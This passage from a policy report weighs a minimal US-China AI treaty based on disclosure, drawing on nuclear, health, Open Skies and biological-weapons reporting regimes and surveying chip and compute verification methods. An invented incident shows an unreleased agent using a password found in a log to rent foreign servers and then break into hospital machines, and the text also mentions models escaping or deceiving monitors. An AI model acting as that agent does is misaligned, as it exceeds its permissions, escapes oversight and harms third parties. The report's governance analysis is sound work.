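Companies in open countries did not consistently score higher than those in closed ones. China's DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both poor but better than Mistral or the American company xAI, which scored 14. The index measures what companies publish, not whether a government would report honestly to a rival, so it does not refute Dodge and Hochberg. But it suggests that companies in democracies will not disclose much unless required to.

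Chinese companies have also been unusually open in letting anyone download the weights of their models. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for more open source, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also stressed security and control in the same speech. That month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access.

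In October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that these could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed. The draft does not cover access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so foreigners could still use such models without downloading them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can close off its models, though it is not doing so now. American authorities have also used export controls to decide who may use some of the most advanced American models, according to MacCarthy.

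Domestic law can make disclosure more reliable. California and the European Union now require transparency about the risks of frontier AI, and even Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, supports transparency rules. But American law cannot make companies in China report to the US government. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore recommends that the United States and China tell each other about their major data centres and the capabilities of their internal models.

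A treaty would not guarantee these reports, as the end of the New START data exchange shows, but it would make it easier to notice when they stopped. A government that misses a report due on a fixed date has visibly broken a promise, and its rivals know to look for the reason, whereas a company that publishes less can say that its practices have changed.

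## Whether disclosure without limits changes what states do

Noticing that a state has stopped reporting matters only if its reports did some good. Because a minimal treaty sets no limits, any benefit has to come from what governments choose to do once they know more. Four older agreements, on nuclear accidents, epidemics, military overflights and biological weapons, give some idea of how often governments act on what they learn. The biological weapons treaty also bans the weapons, but it has no inspectors, and yearly reports are its only formal means of reassurance.

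### Four effects and what prevents them

A warning can help the recipient, as after a reactor accident, even if the sender doesn't change its own behaviour. Warnings fail when they come too late, or when the recipient has no defence or doesn't use the one it has. They also fail when the sender withholds them because it expects to suffer for sending them. *International Health Regulations*, an encyclopedia article, notes that governments may hesitate to report an outbreak if they expect inappropriate travel and trade restrictions.

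Information can also calm a rival. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that without arms control, the United States, China and Russia lean towards worst-case thinking and prepare for conflict. Accurate figures can replace some of the guesses behind those preparations, but they will calm a rival only if it believes them and finds them less frightening than its guesses.

Some governments behave better because others are watching. If everyone can see who reports and who doesn't, a government that lags behind may make an effort to avoid embarrassment. This works only if somebody reads the reports and the government minds being criticised. Perkovich suggests that states without competing parties, independent organisations or free media may find cheating less risky than democracies do. Such states probably also mind criticism less.

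The fourth effect is domestic and doesn't depend on anyone abroad reading the report. A ministry that has to describe the country's laboratories or data centres must first find out what they are doing, and may discover something it wants to fix. But for this to work, the ministry needs the legal power to demand answers, and the people who report to it must not hide bad news.

### When the truth is alarming

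From 1898 Germany passed laws that openly set out how many battleships it would build, and Britain responded by building more. In 1909 the British government suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its published schedule, and ordered eight large warships in one year. By 1912 Germany had far fewer ready than the British had feared. Better information would have prevented the 1909 scare, but the race began with a plan that Germany had announced.

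Whether a disclosure calms or alarms a rival depends on what the rival had assumed. Suppose American planners think China has between 200,000 and a million advanced AI chips, and prepare for a million. If China proves that it has 500,000, they can relax a little. If they had prepared for only 300,000, the same disclosure would make them hurry. Disclosure should therefore help most between rivals that already assume the worst of each other.

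In AI, the size of a country's lead may be the most dangerous fact to reveal. An American government that believed it was eight months ahead of China, as McGuire estimated, might feel able to spend two of those months on testing. If it learned that its lead was only three weeks, it would have a strong reason to skip the tests. China could react the same way to learning that it had almost caught up. A country that found it was too far behind to catch up might stop rushing, or might take larger risks.

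A report that a model tried to escape gives every developer a reason to be careful, but a report that the model can do months of research in a week gives a rival a reason to hurry. One incident can reveal both the danger and the capability. This is an argument for starting with reports about failures, and for describing the model involved only as much as the warning requires.

### The terms of the four agreements

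| | Nuclear accidents (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) | Open Skies (in force 2002) | Biological weapons reports (since 1987) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the duty** | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | An event that may be an international health emergency | Another member's request to fly over | The calendar |
| **Deadline** | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | The host must be ready after 72 hours' notice | 15 April, for the previous year |
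| **Who checks** | Nobody officially; other countries have radiation monitors | The World Health Organization (WHO) can ask questions but not inspect | The visiting crew takes its own photographs | Nobody |
| **Participation or compliance** | 132 states and four international organisations | 197 states; in 2025 they answered 61% of WHO's queries within 24 hours | 34 states at its height, 32 since the United States and Russia left | 113 reports in 2024, a record; 108 from 189 members by 12 September 2025 |

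Only the first two agreements are mainly about warnings. Open Skies is an unusual kind of disclosure because the host doesn't write a report, so it has less opportunity to lie. The biological weapons reports are closest to the routine declarations that an AI treaty might require.

### Nuclear accidents

*Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 31 members of the nuclear convention that run nuclear power plants, including every major nuclear power. The treaty text, published as the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers accidents involving any person or company under a state's jurisdiction or control, so private ownership of a reactor doesn't excuse a government from reporting an accident.

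The convention is much weaker on enforcement. It requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the IAEA passes on the notices it receives without ruling on whether a state should have sent one. The drafters foresaw that some warnings might never come, so a member without nuclear activities that borders a non-member with an active nuclear programme can ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system.

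In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium from a release that no country ever reported to the others. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied any accident at the plant. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that even a real leak fell below the convention's threshold. Japan, by contrast, began informing the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, although nobody could have hidden an accident of that size for long.

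The convention therefore seems to help most when the accident is too big to hide. A government whose accident will be discovered anyway has an agreed reporting form and a telephone number to call, so its neighbours get the details sooner. They need those details because monitors can detect a leak but can't show what is happening inside the reactor. There is little sign that the convention can make a government admit to an accident it hopes to conceal.

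### Epidemics and the start of Covid-19

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country, partly because changes to them take effect without ratification for any state that doesn't object in time. A government must report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: the event is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it might lead to travel or trade restrictions.

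A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its own assessment. In the negotiations after Covid-19, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed a 48-hour limit on that assessment, as a compilation by WHO (2023) shows. The amended notification article, reproduced by the Council of the European Union, contains no such limit. An annex expects countries to be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours, but this is easier to promise than meeting a deadline.

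WHO can partly make up for this because it doesn't have to wait for a government's report. Its staff follow press reports and other informal sources, then ask the government concerned whether the reports are true. According to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), in 2025 WHO assessed 472 events that might have mattered internationally and substantiated 396 of them. It sent governments 255 requests for verification, and they answered 61% within 24 hours.

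That leaves about 100 requests that governments answered late or not at all. Ramakrishnan complains that WHO's report on the regulations doesn't explain what became of them. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for the reasons at the World Health Assembly in May 2026. WHO had also noted delays in an earlier report. A percentage alone doesn't identify any government, so WHO is making little use of publicity to press them.

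The hardest test began on 31 December 2019, when Wuhan's health commission posted a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO staff found the notice online and asked China about it on 1 January. China replied on 3 January, reporting 44 cases, and so missed the regulations' 24-hour deadline for a first answer. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus several days before a Chinese scientist published the genome on 11 January. The government did not confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

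China maintains that it informed WHO openly and promptly. The American government accused China of concealing the outbreak and WHO of being too trusting. Both sides could cite the same dates, because the regulations don't say how quickly a government must reach its own conclusions. Police in Wuhan had also reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues. Local officials may have kept bad news from Beijing as well as from WHO. If so, the duty to report didn't ensure that even China's own government was fully informed.

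Other countries also wasted some of the warning they got. Taiwan, which isn't a member of WHO, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, but many richer and better-connected governments did very little throughout February, the month after WHO declared an emergency. Yet laboratories that had the genome developed tests within days and started work on vaccines almost at once. The value of disclosure depended heavily on whether recipients were ready to use it.

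Honest reporting can also harm the country that does it. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. The next government to find a variant would have good reason to hesitate before reporting it.

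According to *International Health Regulations*, seven major reviews of the Ebola response blamed much of its slowness on poor compliance with the regulations, and agreed that countries' assessments of their own capacities were not good enough. Even so, 191 of the 197 members filed such assessments in 2025.

*The New IHR Amendments 2024* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) describes how weaknesses revealed by Covid-19 led to negotiations on both new regulations and a separate pandemic treaty. The amended regulations came into force in September 2025, though eleven countries, including the United States, rejected them. The United States has also left WHO, which receives states' outbreak reports. It gave WHO's handling of the pandemic as one reason, so a dispute about a few weeks of reporting contributed to its departure.

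### Open Skies and the two withdrawals

Under the Open Skies Treaty, each member accepted a yearly quota of flights over its territory, and any other member could buy copies of the photographs. This arrangement suited smaller European countries, which had no spy satellites of their own. The members carried out more than 1,500 flights.

*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) argues that the United States gained a good deal from the treaty's flights even though it had satellites. Information from the flights was critical in dealing with Russia's activities in Ukraine in 2014. A government can also show pictures taken under a treaty to allies and opponents without revealing its intelligence sources. The flights did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea, but they helped other governments respond, in particular by helping them agree on the facts.

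When the Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, the Russian violations it cited included limits on the length of flights over Kaliningrad and on flights near part of the Georgian border. The United States had been concerned about Russian compliance since at least 2010, so it had used the treaty for a decade while believing that Russia was breaking part of it. Egel and Vaynman think that was sensible, because an agreement that the other side violates may still be worth keeping if it provides information that is hard to get elsewhere.

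Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021. It had asked the remaining members to promise not to share their pictures with the United States, and didn't get the assurances it wanted. Two months later it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Open Skies flights would hardly have prevented this, since Russia invaded even though commercial satellites had photographed its build-up for months and the American government had published warnings. But the warnings did give Ukraine and its allies time to prepare, which is another case of disclosure changing the behaviour of those who receive it.

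### Yearly reports on biology

Members use the reports to describe their research centres and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publications, laws, past weapons work and vaccine factories, according to a September 2025 background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, which helps members carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. The unit has four staff and no power to check anything. Reporting is not a legal duty. Shearer, Potter and colleagues explain in *BWC confidence-building measures* that members originally called the reports "politically binding" and still disagree about whether this obliges them to file.

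For more than three decades, fewer than half of the members filed a report in any year. Participation has since improved quickly. *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025) records figures that the unit's head gave in August 2025. The number of countries meeting the deadline rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025, while the number that had never filed a report fell from 62 to 35. The unit had trained 1,888 people from 145 member states since 2022, which probably helped. Much of the earlier failure to report may therefore have come from a lack of staff and knowledge rather than a wish to hide anything.

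More reports have not brought much more scrutiny. At a 2024 workshop, the unit surveyed about 60 of the convention's national contact points. Only 7% regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59% rarely or never did. About 65% of the reports filed by August 2025 were open to other members but not to the public, so outside researchers could do little to help scrutinise them. Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 53 experts, conclude that the reports have done little to increase confidence that members are complying, and point out that nobody has the job of analysing the reports. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings, suggests that uncertainty about what the reports achieve may discourage countries from filing them.

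The duty to report also has less effect within states than one might hope. Many contact points told the unit that they have no legal authority to demand information from the ministries and laboratories that hold it. Some reports must therefore contain only what these bodies chose to send.

The system failed worst with the Soviet Union, which filed reports from the beginning while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned the most important facts from defectors. In 1992, after a change of government had made the truth easier to tell, Russia used its yearly report to admit that the programme had existed. American officials have complained ever since that Russia's reports don't show what became of it.

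A hostile government can also use reports to make accusations. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States and Ukraine were running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, and complained that their joint work was missing from the yearly reports. A special meeting of the members did not agree on a conclusion, and the Security Council voted down a Russian request for an investigation. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Russia was still pressing its proposal on overseas military laboratories in August 2026.

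Those talks were also considering whether to add verification. The delegates had provisionally agreed on about 90% of a draft text, but they work by consensus, and Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The members' annual meeting the previous December could not even adopt its programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

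Biological weapons haven't become widespread, and CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. But the convention bans the weapons, and that ban would have had some effect even if no state had ever filed a report. A minimal AI treaty would have no such ban.

### Disclosure and trust

Distrust between the countries involved explains less about the failures in these cases than it seems to. The United States and Russia distrusted each other just as much when they abandoned Open Skies as when they kept notifying each other of missile tests. They kept the notices because these made it less likely that either would mistake a test for an attack, while neither feared a comparable disaster from ending the flights.

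Egel and Vaynman similarly argue that in arms control in general, a state doesn't need to trust its rival as long as it believes the rival sees some benefit in cooperating. The United States negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the Soviet Union was openly violating an older agreement. India and Pakistan, which have fought each other repeatedly, still exchange lists of their nuclear facilities under a 1988 agreement. The lists support a promise not to attack those facilities, so each country has a good reason to make its own list accurate.

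Few officials read the biological reports because doing so takes time and nobody has told them what to look for. Mistrust can't explain it either, since most of the members are not rivals and many are close allies.

Trust matters more when the question is what a country intends. Photographs of tanks and lists of laboratories can show what a country has, but not whether it plans to use its tanks or what it would do in a war. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that people who start from different beliefs about a rival's intentions can't settle their disagreement with technical evidence. She thinks American security dialogues with Russia and China under President Obama increased mistrust because each side interpreted the other's position through its own assumptions. More facts about Chinese data centres might similarly fail to change the minds of American hawks and doves.

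These cases also give little reason to expect reporting to build trust. After more than thirty years, India and Pakistan have their lists and little else. The lists are still worth having because they do a small job well, but the lack of further cooperation counts against Bayer's hope that a modest AI agreement would get rivals used to working together.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

Private companies hold most of the important information about AI, and an AI treaty could cover them by copying the nuclear convention's rule on private companies. But governments hear about nuclear accidents quickly because they license the plants and often have inspectors inside them. Few governments have anything comparable at AI companies. A company might also be unsure for days whether a strange event was an accident, an attack or an ordinary bug.

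The record of the nuclear convention suggests that states would cooperate reasonably well when an AI agent attacks foreign networks, but very little when a model misbehaves inside a company's own computers. Even after an attack, the victims might have trouble working out where the attack came from.

The most useful idea to copy comes from the health regulations, which let an international body start from a rumour. After a press report or a whistleblower's tip, a secretariat for AI could ask the government concerned for an answer by the next day. Even if governments answered only 61% of requests on time, that would be far better than nothing. But the secretariat should name the governments that don't answer, which WHO's yearly percentage doesn't do. The deadline would also need to run from when a company first learns of the event, because otherwise a government could delay it by prolonging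 its own assessment.

As with the Omicron travel bans, countries that report an AI incident may be penalised for doing so. A company that reports an escaped model may lose customers and face lawsuits, and other countries may block its products. If the company is Chinese, the United States might respond with tighter export controls. Treaty members could promise not to penalise a country merely for giving a warning, but that promise would be hard to keep when the incident justified blocking the product.

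For AI, overflights like those under the Open Skies Treaty would mainly reveal buildings. A large data centre is visible from above and uses a great deal of power, so a country can learn roughly how much computing its rival has without relying on the rival's honesty. But a photograph can't show whether the chips are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Companies and governments with satellites can already take such pictures, so overflights are less valuable than they were when the treaty was signed in 1992.

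The biological reports are the closest match to AI in subject and the least encouraging. Like AI, biology has both civilian and military uses, and much of the work happens in universities and companies. Low participation matters less for AI, because reports from the United States and China alone would cover most frontier development, but delay matters more. A report filed in April about the previous calendar year can describe events more than fifteen months old, and by then a frontier model may be obsolete.

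An AI treaty would also need staff to read the reports and ask about gaps, and domestic laws that let officials demand information from companies. The biological reports have mostly lacked both. Governments would have to pass these laws before the first report was due. Without them, an American official could report little more than what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already chosen to publish.

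## What members would report and how it could be checked

A law that lets officials question AI companies has to specify what they may ask for, and so does the treaty it implements. The table lists five things they could ask for, and its last column is a rough judgement.

| What to report | Who knows first | What a report would contain | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | The developer and the data centre's operator | Developer, site, dates, planned and actual number of operations | Months, or sooner if a larger run starts |
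| Advanced chips | Chipmakers, cloud companies and other owners | Number and type of chips at each site, and their owner | Slowly, though owners keep adding chips |
| Dangerous-capability tests | The developer and any outside testers | Model version, skill tested, score, and how the testers went about it | Months, or at the next version |
| Unreleased models in use inside companies | The company alone | How far they are ahead of public models, what work they do, and who checks it | Weeks |
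| Serious incidents | The company or the victims | What happened, who is in danger, how to respond, and later the cause | Hours or days for the warning, years for the cause |

### Training runs and chips

Other members can learn from a report on a training run that a new model is coming and roughly how big it will be, but not how capable. A report sent two weeks after a run starts might also arrive after the run has ended. By the figures MIRI's team uses, 100,000 H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in a little over a day and one of 10²⁶ in about 12 days.

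A chip register stays accurate for longer. Because the number of chips a country has limits what it can train, the register also makes other reports harder to fake. If a member declared 50,000 chips and then reported training runs that would have required 200,000, its rivals would know that at least one figure was wrong.

Some of this information is already public. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch could match only 15% of the chips to a specific data centre, partly because it looked only for large data centres. A register would therefore add more information about where chips are than about who owns them.

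### Test results and how quickly they age

Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, give governments the most direct evidence of what a model could do to them. But a low score might mean either that the model can't do the task or that the testers stopped trying too soon. A useful report would include whether the model's safeguards were on and how much time and compute the testers spent trying to get its best performance.

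Even a good test result soon goes out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

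At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that the best models can handle would grow about tenfold between annual reports. With quarterly reports, it would grow by a factor of about 1.8. The biological weapons reports would be a worse pattern to follow than annual reports, because they can lag more than 15 months behind events, and in that time task length would grow by a factor of about 20.

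These calculations don't depend much on METR's exact figure. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, although the task lengths could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 10% error in the doubling time would still mean growth of eightfold to thirteenfold a year. However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and skills in other fields, such as biology, may improve at a different rate.

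Members could also report whenever a new model beat the last one they reported by an agreed margin. This would reveal a sudden jump that a quarterly report might not show until weeks later.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company's most capable model may be available only inside the company. A report on such models could describe what jobs they do, how much of their work people still review, and what they can reach on the company's network. Whether AI has begun to speed up AI research is what a company least wants its competitors to know, but other governments would want to know it above all, because if it has, their other information will go out of date even faster.

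METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this conflict can turn out. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

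METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. A treaty could copy this rule by letting a government withhold details as long as it listed the kinds it withheld. Recipients would still have to trust whoever had seen the full evidence, and neither the United States nor China is likely to trust an assessor from the other.

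### Which incidents count

The contents of an incident report are fairly easy to agree on, since governments have already written lists of what to include. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes what companies are asked to report under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and a root cause analysis.

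Deciding which incidents to report is harder. The United States' September 2026 proposal to China covered incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). That leaves each government a lot of room to decide that an incident doesn't qualify.

Domestic laws are more precise, but most require a report only after harm has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, and New York has adopted the same definition. Under such rules, a company whose model escaped but did no damage might have nothing to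 report, even though other countries would badly want to know.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes that certain events should require a report even if no one has been harmed, as a single case of smallpox does under the International Health Regulations. The three events it names are a model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model's weights leaving the developer's computers without permission, and the developer losing control of a model.

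The team tried its full set of eight criteria on ten incidents. The criteria called for international coordination in five cases, an alert in two and no international response in three. Those three included an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, and a credible warning that went no further. Criteria written to cover near misses can therefore still exclude some of them.

### Thresholds, timing and recipients

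A treaty could require reports on training runs above a certain size or on models above a certain level of ability. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban the largest runs. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The two with the highest limit would also require a licence for runs starting at 10²⁵. A reporting duty can start lower than a ban, since an unnecessary report takes a company only some staff time.

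But any fixed number goes out of date as developers learn to train models with less computation. Members could avoid this by reporting their ten largest runs each quarter, whatever their size.

MIRI's team chose a threshold based on size because developers can't apply one based on ability in advance. An ability threshold also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, because a model that hasn't shown a dangerous skill needs no report. A treaty could combine the two by requiring developers to test models above a certain size and to file a fuller report on any that show dangerous skills.

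Advance notice of training runs is more useful than notice afterwards because other members can still ask questions. But companies often change their plans, so a member should also send the final figures after the run. Other members should receive test results before a company puts a model into wide use, including among its own staff.

A company can report faster than a government, and usually knows more. But a Chinese company that told the US government about an accident before telling its own would be in serious trouble, so companies would have to report to their own governments, which would have a fixed deadline for passing the reports on.

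Warnings should go to every member that might be at risk. A model that escapes in California could attack Brazil as easily as China, so a channel between two rivals would leave most potential victims uninformed. Chip locations and test results are more sensitive than warnings. A secretariat could hold them and publish only totals, but it would be an obvious target for spies. Two rivals could instead exchange them directly, which would keep them in fewer hands, but other members would learn nothing. In either case, a government should be able to mark parts of a report as confidential, as members of the nuclear convention can.

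### A sample clause and an invented incident

A clause on incidents might combine the three events that Gomez and colleagues name with deadlines from NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and generally a final report within a month, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026). The clause could read:

1. A developer must tell its government within 12 hours of first suspecting that one of its AI systems has acted outside its control, that a model's weights have left its computers without permission, or that a model has given real help to someone building a weapon of mass destruction. It must do so even if nobody has come to harm.
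2. The government must warn the secretariat and every member at risk within 24 hours of the developer's first suspicion, even if it has not finished its own assessment.
3. The warning must give the time of the event, the kind of system, the networks in danger and any technical details that recipients need to protect themselves. It may leave out the developer's name and the model's design.
4. The government must send a fuller account within 72 hours of the developer's first suspicion, and a final report on the cause within a month.

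Suppose a company in California is testing an unreleased agent on long programming jobs. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, the agent finds a password in a log file, uses it to rent servers from a cloud company abroad, and keeps working there. When it runs short of computing power, it starts breaking into poorly protected machines, including some in Japanese and Chinese hospitals.

**Detection.** The company's software flags the traffic within minutes, but it also flags hundreds of harmless events that night, and nobody checks the alerts. At 9 a.m. an engineer asks about an odd bill, and the time limit for reporting starts. This is quite realistic. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

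The company has until 9 p.m. on Monday to report. Its managers may spend the day arguing over whether the agent was out of control or had only used an access right that somebody forgot to remove. The clause uses the word "suspecting" to prevent this delay, but a company that expects lawsuits will want to be sure before it reports.

California's law might not require a report, because nobody has died or been injured. If the agent had deceived the company's monitors and seriously raised the risk of a catastrophe, the company would have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office. It would have 24 hours if it saw an imminent risk to life, perhaps because of the hospitals. The EU's law allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Most of these deadlines are much too long for an agent that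 is still moving between networks.

**National assessment.** The government has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, but it has reasons to take longer. Officials will want to know whether a foreign spy planted the password. The agent may be using a software flaw that an American intelligence agency also uses and wants to keep secret. Admitting that an American model is inside Chinese hospitals is also embarrassing. The second paragraph of the clause requires a warning despite these concerns. If the company reports late, the government breaks the treaty too, so it has a reason to police its companies.

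**Notice to members.** At the deadline it is around midnight in Beijing and later in Tokyo, so each country needs someone on duty who can act. Hospitals can block the rented servers almost at once if the warning lists their addresses, but a warning that "an AI system may pose risks to networks" would be nearly useless.

The cloud company abroad might have noticed the agent earlier, but its own country may not require it to tell anyone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that these countries lack rules on serious incidents more often than on any other subject. Of 105 entries on serious incidents, 78 record a missing rule. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI, but only two on serious incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also checks whether countries' reporting rules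 cover near misses and whether officials have published records of how they handled particular incidents. A treaty could require countries to have both before they join.

**Follow-up.** The government sends its fuller account by Thursday at 9 a.m. The company has shut down the rented servers and thinks it has found everything the agent left behind. The final report should explain why the agent went looking for more computing power, which is what other developers most need to know. The company may object that explaining this would help its competitors, and under a treaty without inspectors, nobody abroad could make it say more.

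If everyone reports right at the deadline, the first warning reaches other countries 31 hours after the escape. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time. The clause would help other countries limit the damage and clean up afterwards, but companies' security teams would also need a way to contact each other directly in the first few hours.

### Ways of checking a report

A treaty that only requires reports can work with weaker checks than a ban needs. A country that hides a tenth of its chips from a register gains some secrecy, but not a forbidden model. Rivals would still want some reason to believe the reports.

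*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and checking that nobody did a large amount of computing without declaring it. Members could do both without giving each other chips or models.

| Method | What it could confirm | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how big it is | In use |
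| Sales and shipping records | Who bought the chips | In use, but open to forgery |
| On-site inspection | That the declared chips are there | Ready to use |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | False reports, hidden sites and concealed incidents | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
| Location checks by signal delay | That a chip is roughly where its owner says | Prototype, with a commercial version in development |
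| Power sensors near the chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Laboratory measurements |
| Recorders on a data centre's network | Whether the declared work explains the traffic | Outline design |
| Chips that attest to their own use | What a chip has run | Basic features on sale; versions that rivals could trust still need research |

**Satellite and power data.** According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building, while a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and a country that tried hard might hide considerably more chips. Even so, satellites are a reasonable way to check whether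 a member has left its biggest data centres out of its reports.

Electricity use is limited evidence of what chips are doing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the power draw of Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden computing slightly larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. If the inspector could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the amount that could stay hidden fell to about 6% of that capacity.

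But rerunning the work requires a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's code, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as hard to achieve. Researchers are still working on better sensors, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the electric current in a newer chip, the H200.

**Chip records.** Tracking chips from the factory may work better than searching for buildings. Brundage describes bottlenecks in chipmaking, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think records could leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

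Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a cheap way to check a register of AI chips. They designed it for American export controls but think such methods could also serve a treaty. An official picks serial numbers at random, and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to send in those chips. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a request for 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Owners would send the chips to an American embassy or trade office, so a treaty between rivals would need a neutral location instead.

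Measuring signal delay could make such checks routine. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is fairly near the server. An owner can delay the reply on purpose, so a slow one doesn't show that the chip is far away. Unusually fast private cables can also make a chip seem closer than it is.

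Researchers have tried a rudimentary version of location checks on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A US bill that would require location checks on exported chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

In a **managed inspection**, the host controls where visitors go and covers up what they don't need to see. Inspectors can count chips and read serial numbers without looking at any code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

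Hosts can also deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines they had already shipped, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check everyone's identity and confirm that the equipment works. Video inspections are cheaper, but a host could fake the pictures with AI, so the inspector should ask to see things that nobody could have prepared.

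**Chips that attest to their own use.** *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the most ambitious idea, a small security processor attached to each AI chip that could produce checkable claims about what the chip had done. A developer could then prove the size of a training run without revealing the model.

Each country would suspect the other of building in a secret way to bypass the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if the processors disagree. They also suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices.

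In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one version of this hardware could be ready in less than two years. Some existing Nvidia chips have a simpler feature, a protected mode that runs only approved code. This mode could help confirm that testers examined the same model the company uses, although it might not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

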